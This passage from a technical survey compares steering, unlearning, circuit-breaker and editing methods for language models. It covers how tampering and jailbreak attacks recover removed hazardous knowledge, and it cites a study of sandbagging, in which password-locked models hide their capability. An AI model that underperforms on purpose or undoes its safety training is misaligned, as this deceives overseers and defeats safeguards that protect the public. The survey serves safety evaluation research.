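Here v̂ and k̂ are v and Wᵀv, each scaled to length 1. Wᵀv is the input pattern that already makes this component push along v. λ is positive for components that push along v on average, negative for those that push against it, and zero for those that do little of either.

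Suppose that v̂ is (1, 0), k̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 1. The input (3, 4) points in the same direction as k̂, and the edit shifts the component's output by (5, 0). The input (4, −3) is at right angles to k̂, so the edit causes no shift. Ordinary steering would shift both outputs by the same amount, so Steer2Edit is not equivalent to adding the steering vector that inspired it.

In experiments with performance on unrelated tasks held equal, Steer2Edit beat the strongest of three steering methods by 17.2% on average at resisting jailbreaks, 9.8% at truthfulness and 12.2% at shortening the model's reasoning. Merely storing the steering vector in the weights would not have produced these differences.

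### Prompts as temporary weight changes

Prompting seems to leave the weights out of it altogether, but Dherin and colleagues proved that its effect on a simple transformer layer equals that of a rank-one change to the MLP's first weight matrix W. Let a be the vector that the attention part passes to the MLP without the examples in the prompt, and let a + d be the vector with them. The change

M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

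makes (W + M)a equal to W(a + d), so the MLP continues as if the examples were there.

For instance, let the MLP's weights be 1 and 2, and let the examples change its input from (2, 1) to (3, 1). The activation rises from 4 to 5. Wd is 1 and ‖a‖² is 5, so M is (0.4, 0.2) and the new weights are 1.4 and 2.2. With the old input, the new weights give 1.4×2 + 2.2×1 = 5. But the change is right only for this word. If the examples change the next word's input from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the activation should rise from 2 to 3, but the new weights give 2.2 for the old input.

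Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" because the model's weights don't actually change. In layers where the input also bypasses the MLP, the equivalent change has two parts, a rank-one matrix that they compare to ROME's edits and a vector that they compare to steering vectors. Goldwaser and colleagues extended the proof to modern designs such as Gemma and Llama. They tested it on Gemma 3 by recalculating the changes for every word, and the patched model without the prompt matched the original model with the prompt almost perfectly. But the basic formula was unstable at low numerical precision, so it may need adjustments to work in practice.

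An edit that has to be recalculated for every word is of little use, so Mazzawi and colleagues looked for a single change that fits many words as well as possible. The constant vector with the smallest squared error is the average of the individual differences. This gives a reason for the averaging in contrastive activation addition, which its designers had justified by results. Mazzawi and colleagues call the average a "thought vector", a term that Lipton and Steinhardt had criticised in an older use, combine it with a similarly fitted "thought matrix", and store both in the model.

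These fixed changes worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. An instruction to rewrite toxic sentences, converted into a weight change using ten examples, cut toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about as much as the instruction did in the prompt, but the rewritten sentences were less faithful to the reference versions. On capital cities, accuracy was 47.6% with the fixed change and 79.0% with the prompt. With 32 invented dictionary entries, the changed model answered 91% of questions correctly in the wording used to compute the change, but only 42.7% in new wordings.

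Woo and colleagues measured the contributions of the vector and the matrix separately. Their method, Attention-Patching, fits a weight change and a bias change to the effect of the examples and merges both into the attention layers. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was as follows.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 73.5 |
| Examples in the prompt | 78.6 |
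| Bias change only | 72.8 |
| Weight change only | 80.6 |
| Both | 80.7 |

The bias change is the same kind of average that contrastive activation addition uses, and on its own it did no better than leaving the examples out. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that varies with the input, which a constant steering vector cannot supply. Woo and colleagues call the method "adaptive steering", although it permanently changes the weights.

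### Control, persistence and testing

Even an exact equivalence covers only the model's responses while the intervention is in place. If a company stores the vector (2, −1) in the bias, it can't simply switch the vector off between queries, as it could with run-time steering, and every copy of the model file keeps the change. To undo the change, a user needs to know the vector or compare the file with an earlier version. Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage that models edited with Steer2Edit run on standard software, but they warn that people could pass on such models without a clear record of what was changed.

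A jailbreak test that only varies the prompt should give the same result for the vector and the bias if rounding makes no difference. A tampering test may give different results. Someone who controls the software can delete the line of code that adds the vector, but deleting it doesn't affect a bias stored in the file. Further fine-tuning may also change the stored bias but not the vector in the software.

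If two models are equivalent, test results for one also apply to the other, but the equivalence adds no new results. If nobody has attacked a steered model, storing its vector in the weights leaves the new model just as untested. Approximate conversions need their own tests because the two models may differ on exactly the inputs an attacker would choose. Sun and colleagues ran jailbreak attacks on their edited models, but both attacks, GCG and ADV-LLM, change only the prompt, so they give little indication of whether an attacker could reverse the edits by fine-tuning.

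## Experiments that compare differently named methods under one protocol

Researchers can use algebra to show that two methods are the same in only a few simple cases. In other cases, they can apply each method to a copy of the same model and run the same tests on both copies. Such experiments have found large differences between methods that share a name and small differences between some methods with different names.

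### Eight unlearning methods on one model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods, including RMU and representation rerouting (RR), to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. Each method trained the model on 1,600 texts from the same WMDP forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia. The researchers saved eight versions of the model from each training run and added one public model, for a total of 65. They tried 11 kinds of attack on each model. Five changed only the model's input, and six tampered with its activations or weights.

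They ranked the methods by an "unlearning score",

[(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − chance).

W and W′ are the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after unlearning, where random guessing gives 0.25. U and U′ are the corresponding scores for general ability, based half on MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, and half on two multiple-choice tests. The original model scores 0, and a model that drops to chance on biology without losing general ability scores 1.

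RR lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96. RMU lowered biology accuracy by the same amount but general ability by 0.06, for a score of 0.84. The table shows the best version of each method.

| Method | Unlearning score | Biology accuracy | After strongest input attack | After strongest tampering attack | MT-Bench |
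|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Representation Noising | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
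| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The whole gap between RR's score of 0.96 and RMU's 0.84 comes from general ability, mostly from the written answers, and not from how much knowledge each method removed. The score also excludes the attack results, in which RR held up better against changes to the input and RMU held up better against tampering. TAR resisted tampering best, but its models could barely write fluent text.

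Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. On 64 of the 65 models, it recovered at least as much as the best input attack. A method that has passed only input-attack tests may be much weaker than it looks, whether its designers call it unlearning or circuit breaking.

### Representation rerouting as unlearning and as refusal training

Che and colleagues also tested nine ready-made models for resistance to jailbreaks, including the public RR model from the designers of circuit breakers. RR therefore appears twice in their list of defences, once as an unlearning method and once as a "refusal-tuned" model. The second label is only loosely accurate, because the public model tends to produce nonsense instead of refusing.

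| | RR as unlearning | RR as refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | Che and colleagues | The designers of circuit breakers |
| Texts to act on | Biology papers | Harmful answers on many subjects |
| Aim | Lose knowledge of one topic | Fail to complete harmful answers |
| Measure | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | An automated grader's rating of compliance with harmful requests |

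Listing RR and TAR in both lists is reasonable, since the labels describe what each model was trained for. But results from one list don't carry over to the other. The score of 0.96 is for the biology model and can't be used to judge how often the public model complies with a jailbreak. The two sets of experiments do agree on tampering, which also defeated all the ready-made safety-trained models.

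### Unlearning and refusal training on the same topics

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of Zephyr-7B to test whether unlearning protects a model any better than training it to refuse. Two versions had undergone unlearning on hazardous topics, one with RMU and the other with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less probable. The third was trained with a preference method (DPO) to favour refusals over correct answers on the same topics. Because a model can refuse a question it is able to answer, the researchers scored whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability.

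| Accuracy (%) | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, no attack | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Hazardous biology, read from the best intermediate layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Hazardous biology, after the most effective attack | – | 64.7 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

Without an attack, the three methods look almost the same. Both unlearning methods left less knowledge that could be read from the intermediate layers than refusal training did, which fits their names. But under attack, the RMU model regained all its accuracy and the NPO model regained the least, with the refusal-trained model in between. Most of the attacks did not change the weights, and the fine-tuning used very little text, so the knowledge had probably remained in the models. Łucki and colleagues concluded that current unlearning methods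 largely obscure hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it.

The comparison has two weaknesses. RMU used documents as training data, whereas NPO and DPO used questions that GPT-4 wrote from those documents. DPO also reduced the model's general knowledge much more than RMU did, so a version of DPO that preserved more of it might have scored differently.

The choice of methods also depended on the definition of "unlearning". Łucki and colleagues excluded Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, which they say outperforms other methods, because it filters prompts and leaves the weights unchanged. The same rule would have excluded GUARD-IT and ARIA.

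### A capability that rerouting gated and left intact

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. They trained models to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a password. In 11 such models, without the password, a fixed change to the activations recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden accuracy. When they applied RR on top of the password training, the same technique recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

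The capability was still there; Le and colleagues describe it as "gated, not destroyed". With the password, the rerouted model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of its earlier level, and detaching RR's LoRA adapter restored the earlier model. This supports Ren and colleagues' argument that LoRA methods cannot erase knowledge. But the experiment used a model that was supposed to keep working with a password, so it does not show how much an attacker could recover from a model that RR had trained to fail on a topic in every context.

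The fine-tuning result seems to conflict with that of Che and colleagues, who recovered more than 30 percentage points of biology accuracy from their RR model by fine-tuning. The two teams trained RR on different texts and for different purposes, so both results may be right.

The studies may also have measured different things. Le and colleagues repeated their test on a rerouted model that other researchers had released. They recovered 89% of the hidden accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they counted only 35% as real recovery. The multiple-choice result alone would suggest that the attack had almost completely undone the circuit breaker. Che and colleagues measured biology knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so their figures may overstate how much useful text an attacker could get from the RR model.

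### Prompts, vectors and fine-tuning as ways to steer

For their steering benchmark, AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues compared steering vectors with prompting and fine-tuning. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and used each method to make two Gemma 2 models bring the concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (i) and its fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

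3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers picked the best of 14 settings on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
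| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography (a PCA method) | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.026 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that representation steering is still far behind prompting and fine-tuning. That conclusion depends partly on how they classified LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning). Their abstract lists representation fine-tuning among the "representation-based techniques", but in their results they count LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, not as steering. If they had counted it as steering, the best representation steering method would rank second, ahead of LoRA and full fine-tuning.

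The ranking also changes with the task, and a direction that detects a concept well may be poor for steering. AXBENCH includes a second test of whether a method can detect a concept in a text, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 0.940 and the difference of means scored 0.942, but the probe did less than half as well as the difference of means at steering.

Abbreviations can also mislead. Wu and colleagues use "LAT" for linear artificial tomography, while Che and colleagues use it for latent adversarial training, a way of making models more robust. Wu and colleagues also class circuit breakers (RR) as "representation-based control" but did not test them, so their ranking gives no evidence about RR.

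*On representation steering* (2025), a Stanford NLP follow-up by AXBENCH's lead author, appeared half a year later. It reports that newer methods had narrowed the gap but still trailed prompting. It also disputes the common claim that steering vectors are worth using because they take little computation. Once a conversation runs to a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words), a steering prompt adds well under 1% to the computation. When the goal is to suppress a concept, however, a jailbreak can override the prompt, and the paper reports that a trained intervention called RePS resisted jailbreaks that defeated prompts. The ranking for adding a concept may therefore be a poor guide to methods that aim to suppress something, such as unlearning and circuit breaking.

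Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AXBENCH was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on labels that another language model had written for the autoencoders' unnamed features. They instead matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. With tags from several of the sites, the features steered about as well as AXBENCH's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompts.

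This is good evidence that poor labels had lowered the autoencoders' scores, but weaker evidence that the autoencoders match LoRA. The LoRA score came from the original study, which used different concepts and layers. Prompting, which Jørgensen and Hansen did rerun, also scored higher with the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. They reply that easier concepts alone would not explain why the features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating.

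### Editing methods as unlearning baselines

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, turned model editing into a form of unlearning by replacing the stored fact with a refusal, such as "I don't know". They compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods on 40 real facts that the models had learned in their original training and 20 invented facts about contracts that the researchers had taught them by fine-tuning.

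Their summary score is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on the forget set, plus the same overlap on the retain set. The ideal score is 2, and a model that has forgotten everything or nothing scores about 1. The scores below, for two methods of each kind, come from their reported overlaps. AlphaEdit changes the weights only in directions that should not affect other knowledge, and WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory. Gradient difference trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set.

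| Method | Usual name | Real facts, Llama 2 | Real facts, Mistral | Invented facts, Llama 2 | Invented facts, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Editing | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| WISE | Editing | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| Gradient difference | Unlearning | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| DPO | Unlearning | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |

Li and colleagues' claim that the editing methods AlphaEdit and WISE beat all the unlearning methods on knowledge from the original training holds for Llama 2 but not for Mistral, where gradient difference did best. On the invented facts, an unlearning method did best on each model. DPO did best on Llama 2 but scored below both editing methods on Mistral, where gradient difference did best. The researchers suggest that models may store the two kinds of knowledge differently, and that editing methods were designed for knowledge from the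 original training.

A small change in procedure could matter more than the choice of method. At first, Llama 2 could answer almost no questions after the researchers applied ROME or a related method, MEMIT. When they merged the questions in groups of five and gave each group a single refusal, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63 on a set of 80 facts, compared with 1.64 for AlphaEdit and 1.60 for gradient difference.

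Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used a stricter standard, comparing each method with a model retrained without the forget set. They tested three editing methods and four unlearning baselines on TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious people. A p-value above 0.05 meant no statistically significant difference from the retrained model, and none of the baselines reached 0.05. Among the editing methods, ROME reached 0.121 when the new answer was the word "dummy", but its score for general usefulness was only 0.153, against 0.614 for the retrained model. IKE did best, with a p-value of 0.249 and a usefulness score of 0.473.

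IKE puts examples of the desired answers into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, so the most successful "editing" method in this experiment was a kind of prompting. Its results came closest to looking like deletion, but the model gives its original answers again when the examples are left out. Hossain and Kagal acknowledge that this limits its use where people can access the model's internal knowledge.

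WISE was one of the better methods in the study by Li and colleagues, but it made the model forget almost nothing in Hossain and Kagal's. The version that Hossain and Kagal used did not apply its edits while the model was generating text, so the model wrote the same answers as before. The opposite results are therefore due more to the software than to the method.

Another reason to try editing methods for unlearning is that they can need less GPU memory. According to *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026), editing methods could unlearn facts about a person or thing on a single 40 GB GPU, whereas full fine-tuning of the same model needed two 80 GB GPUs. Unlearning methods can also be used for editing. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) updates facts with an unlearning method by putting the new versions of the facts in the retain set, so that the model learns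 them.

### Effects of the model, the data and the tuning

Conditions can still differ between methods tested under a shared protocol. Che and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately and followed its original design, so they trained a LoRA adapter for RR but changed the weights directly for RMU. The difference between the two methods' results under tampering could come from the loss, the adapter, the choice of layers or the settings. All 65 models were also derived from a single base model, and the researchers warn that other models may behave differently.

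A model's size can change a result. Turani and colleagues tested one variant of NPO on three Llama models, using the same forget set each time. Its forgetting score was 0.43 on the model with 1 billion weights, 0.15 on the one with 3 billion and 0.35 on the one with 8 billion, while a retrained model scored between 0.61 and 0.62 at all three sizes. A comparison on the middle model alone would have made this variant look much worse than its rivals.

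Two methods that get clearly different results under fair conditions differ in some way that matters for that test, whatever their names. Similar results are harder to interpret. For example, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared RMU with MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking is also called unlearning, but its loss is close to that of RR because it pushes the outputs of a model's MLPs towards right angles with the original outputs. On cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and MLP Breaking lowered it to 27.3%. After an attacker retrained the models on part of the forget set, accuracy on the rest rose to 54.6% for RMU and 55.8% for MLP Breaking.

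The two losses gave different results when Xiao and colleagues combined each with another technique, though they look interchangeable on the evidence above. The technique keeps training away from the directions in which activations vary most, because retraining easily reverses changes there. With it, accuracy after the attack was 50.5% for RMU and 37.2% for MLP Breaking.

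## Repeat tests of steering methods that share a name

Several teams have re-tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers a model with an average difference between activations, but few of them repeated the original test exactly. Their results can disagree because they applied different interventions under the same name, because they measured success differently, or because steering really works better on some models and behaviours than on others. Only the last reason concerns steering itself, and a reader can be confident of it only when the intervention and the measure stayed the same.

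### An early re-test of CAA and ITI

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that a test of steering should have four properties. The model should generate open-ended text, as it would in use. The score should reflect the probability the model assigns to a text, not just which text it produces. Scores should be comparable across behaviours, and the test should compare the steered model with the unsteered one.

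Two small demonstrations supported the first two requirements. A CAA vector for corrigibility made Llama 2 7B Chat agree to a change in its tone when the question included answer options, but not when the options were removed. A vector for myopia, meaning a preference for immediate rewards, seemed to fail, since the model's answer was still to wait for a better car. But the model had assigned the words "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 0.39, so another run could have produced the opposite answer.

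For the main test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts from the CAA paper. GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. Successful steering should make the first more probable and the second less so. The table shows how steering changed a rescaled log-probability for the quarter of the texts where the unsteered model's preference for the target behaviour was weakest.

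| Method and target | Rise for matching texts | Fall for opposing texts |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, more hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The myopia vector made both kinds of text less probable. Pres and colleagues concluded that CAA was less effective than earlier work had reported.

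However, Panickssery and colleagues had also tested free writing in the original CAA paper. On the same model, adding the vector raised GPT-4's average rating for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70. GPT-4 rated what the steered model wrote, while Pres and colleagues measured the probability of sentences that GPT-4 had written and that Llama 2 might never produce, a weakness they acknowledge. Pres and colleagues also used twice the steering strength. The conflict over corrigibility is therefore probably more about measurement than about whether the vector works.

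### The CAA paper and a larger study compared

The CAA paper reports consistent steering of multiple-choice answers for all seven behaviours it covers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), who say they follow the CAA protocol in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that many behaviours hardly responded. In several datasets, the vector pushed answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions, which they call "anti-steerable".

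The table assigns the differences between the two studies to the three possible causes.

| | CAA paper | Tan and colleagues | Possible cause of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they add the vector | Every position after the user's prompt | The last position | Intervention |
| Length of the vector | Equal for all behaviours | The average difference as computed | Intervention |
| Score for one question | Probability of the matching answer | Difference between the two answers' logits | Measure |
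| Summary | Average over 50 questions | Slope of the score as strength increases, also for each question separately | Measure |
| Behaviours | Seven | 40 datasets | Real variation |
| Models | Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | Real variation |

The change of position probably matters little here. In a multiple-choice test, the answer letter comes almost immediately after the prompt, so the two rules pick out nearly the same positions. The vector's length affects how strongly steering changes one behaviour compared with another, but it can't easily explain why steering shifts the answers to some questions in the wrong direction.

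The choice of measure matters more, because the same outputs can count as a success on one measure and a failure on another. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. Suppose the matching answer leads by 4 logits on one question and is tied on another, and steering changes these leads to 7 and −1. The average lead rises from 2 to 3, but the average probability of the matching answer falls from 0.74 to 0.63, because the first answer was already almost certain. Either average would also hide that steering moved the second question the wrong way.

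The two papers may therefore conflict less than they seem to. The CAA paper's main results are averages, and an average effect can be positive even when steering works badly on many individual questions. Braun (2025) writes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a table in the CAA paper itself shows small average effects and low reliability for several datasets.

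Tan and colleagues used one procedure for all 40 datasets and still found large differences in how easily the models could be steered. Datasets that were easy to steer on Llama tended to be easy on Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The researchers concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, not the model. Part of the variation came from the answer format. On some datasets the models were easier to steer towards the letter A, and on others towards B, even though the researchers had balanced the letters when they computed the vectors.

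### Five methods in one codebase

Running every method in the same software is one way to rule out differences in procedure. Siu, Crispino and colleagues did this for five steering methods, including CAA, in *SteeringSafety* (2026). Their benchmark first appeared in 2025 as SteeringControl, with 17 datasets and two models, and now has 18 datasets and three main models. They point out that earlier studies had used from 12 to more than 1,000 prompts. The 2025 version also noted that studies of the same behaviour defined it differently and extracted directions in different ways.

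In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues break each method down into how it computes a direction, how researchers choose the layer and strength, and how the method applies the direction. This helps clarify some confusing names. CAA and a method they call DIM both compute the direction as a difference of means, but CAA adds it to the activations, whereas DIM projects it out of them throughout the model. In AXBENCH, "difference of means" referred to adding the vector, so its low score there is not evidence about DIM. *SteeringSafety* also credits CAA inconsistently, to Turner and colleagues in one place and to Panickssery and colleagues in another.

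The benchmark measures effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.25. A second measure, "entanglement", is the typical size of the changes on all the tests the researchers were not trying to affect. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gave the following results for CAA.

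| Target | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing refusal | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Reducing hallucination | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Reducing bias | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |

CAA did best on Llama every time. Because the code and scoring were the same, this is better evidence of real variation between models than a comparison of separate papers. The evidence is still imperfect because an automatic search chose the layer and strength separately for each model. A high ratio can also reflect small side effects rather than a large benefit, and no method achieved even 20% of the possible improvement on bias.

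Other methods were better at suppressing refusal. DIM and a related method, ACE, achieved more than half of the possible change on Llama and Qwen. Side effects could be serious and hard to predict. Scores for social behaviours, such as avoiding sycophancy, fell by up to 76%, and steering against hallucination shifted political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another.

The results also depended on a filter that is not part of the original CAA method. It rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without the filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. A reader who sees only "CAA" in a results table can't tell whether the researchers used the filter.

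Siu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods was fairly stable across three sizes of Qwen. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* reports that CAA becomes less effective as models grow. Its fitted formula gives a peak effect of about 0.21 for the model with 7 billion weights, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. But the formula has three adjustable constants and the study covered only three models, so the close fit is weak evidence for a general law. The study also tested only refusal, and left stronger vectors for large models to future work. The two papers' findings are compatible, because all the methods could weaken together.

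### Steering towards a letter instead of a judgement

Most tests of CAA use multiple-choice questions both to compute the vector and to evaluate it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a vector affects the model's judgement or only its preference for an answer letter. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in different settings as taboo, normal or expected. They computed vectors on questions where A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed what the letters stood for without changing the vectors.

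If a vector towards "expected" controls the judgement, it should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected", but if it controls the letter, it should keep favouring C. The table gives the average shifts for four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the judgement |
|---|---|---|
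| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

These are changes in the logarithm of the ratio between two letters' probabilities, and a change of 3 multiplies that ratio by about 20. When the letters are unchanged, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. In all five of the other versions, the shift towards the original letter was larger, and in two of them the model moved away from the intended judgement.

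Gao and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. The effect was weaker with the new symbols, but it still depended more on a symbol's place in its sequence (C, Z and 3 are all third) than on its row on the page. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length kept 96.3% of the letter effect. When the researchers computed the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

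The pattern did not hold in every test. Qwen followed the judgement more than the letter when the options were shuffled, and a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions showed the reverse pattern in all five versions. The letter pattern did appear on NormBank with a method modelled on ITI, in all three models tested, and it appeared overall on a dataset about logical relations between sentences.

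Gao and colleagues use the name "CAA" for a procedure that differs from the 2023 one, so their results do not establish that the 2023 CAA vectors mainly encode letters. They compare pairs of situations instead of pairs of answers, record activations before the answer instead of at the answer letter, and keep the meaning of the letters fixed. They also steer about three-quarters of the way through each model, whereas the CAA paper used layer 13 of 32 for the 7B model. Halfway through the models, they found that the shift towards the judgement was slightly larger than the shift towards the letter. Their experiment does show that a high score in the format used to compute a vector does not establish what the vector controls.

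The same paper also includes a test much closer to a repeat of the original work. Gao and colleagues applied the public CAA vectors for three behaviours to both Llama 2 models and had three language models rate 918 open-ended answers. The ratings agreed closely with human judges' ratings on a sample of 180 answers. The results are shown beside the CAA paper's figures, with the score before steering on the left of each arrow.

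| Behaviour | CAA paper, multiple choice (13B) | CAA paper, free writing (7B) | Gao and colleagues, multiple choice | Gao and colleagues, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.54 → 0.78 | 3.28 → 3.84 | Rise | +1.60 |
| Refusal | 0.78 → 0.86 | 4.62 → 4.62 | Large rise | −0.13, not significant |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 1.26 | −0.48 | +1.11 |

The two teams used different scales, but their results agree in direction. Adding the refusal vector affected the multiple-choice answers but not the free writing, and adding the sycophancy vector did the reverse. This replicates a result that the CAA paper's summary obscures by describing steering as working for all seven behaviours. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same vector on the same model by choosing different tests.

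### Predicting where steering will be unreliable

Braun's thesis, which became public in February 2026, is also close to a repeat test. It uses the same Llama 2 model, layer and logit score as Tan and colleagues, and 36 datasets chosen to match theirs. Braun found two properties of the training data that predict how well a vector will work.

One measure of how reliable a steering vector is likely to be is how well the differences between activations agree with their average. Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (7, 1) and (−1, 7), while two other pairs give (3, 5) and (3, 3). Both sets average to (3, 4), so CAA would compute the same vector from either. But the cosine between each difference and the average is 0.71 in the first set and about 0.99 in the second. By Braun's measure, steering should be more reliable in the second case.

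The other predictor is how clearly the vector separates examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. Braun measures each activation's position along the vector and calculates

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two groups and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 8 and 4 and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 4. If the standard deviations are 4, the groups overlap heavily and d′ is only 1.

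Braun also computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer regardless of the kind of prompt. This supports Tan and colleagues' view that much of the unreliability comes from the behaviours and datasets. It also suggests that someone who repeats a test with a different prompt format may get a noticeably different vector but a similar result.

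Braun's explanation is that one fixed direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* identifies a related limitation of CAA, which adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. Both explanations are plausible, but Braun's evidence consists of correlations on one model, which do not establish the cause. The predictors are still useful because researchers can calculate them from the training examples before running any steering tests.

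### What a replication needs

The name "CAA" leaves out most of what someone would need to repeat a test. The studies above differ on nearly all of it.

| Detail | How studies of "CAA" differ |
|---|---|
| Layer | Layer 13 in the 7B model; three-quarters of the way through; chosen by a search |
| Token positions | After the user's prompt; the last position only; every position |
| Strength | 1, 2 or 0.8; chosen from −3 to 3; with or without equalising the vectors' lengths |
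| Data format | Pairs of answers or pairs of situations; letters balanced or fixed; dozens to thousands of examples |
| Choice of settings | Largest effect on test questions; best validation score, with or without a limit on side effects |
| Scoring | Probability, logit difference, probability of prewritten text, or ratings of the model's own text |

Vectors differ in length, so "strength 1" can mean quite different changes in two papers. Scores can also be unclear. The CAA paper describes GPT-4's ratings as running from 1 to 10, yet some of its reported averages are 0. Anyone repeating the test would need the exact grading prompt, and probably the code, to know what those scores mean.

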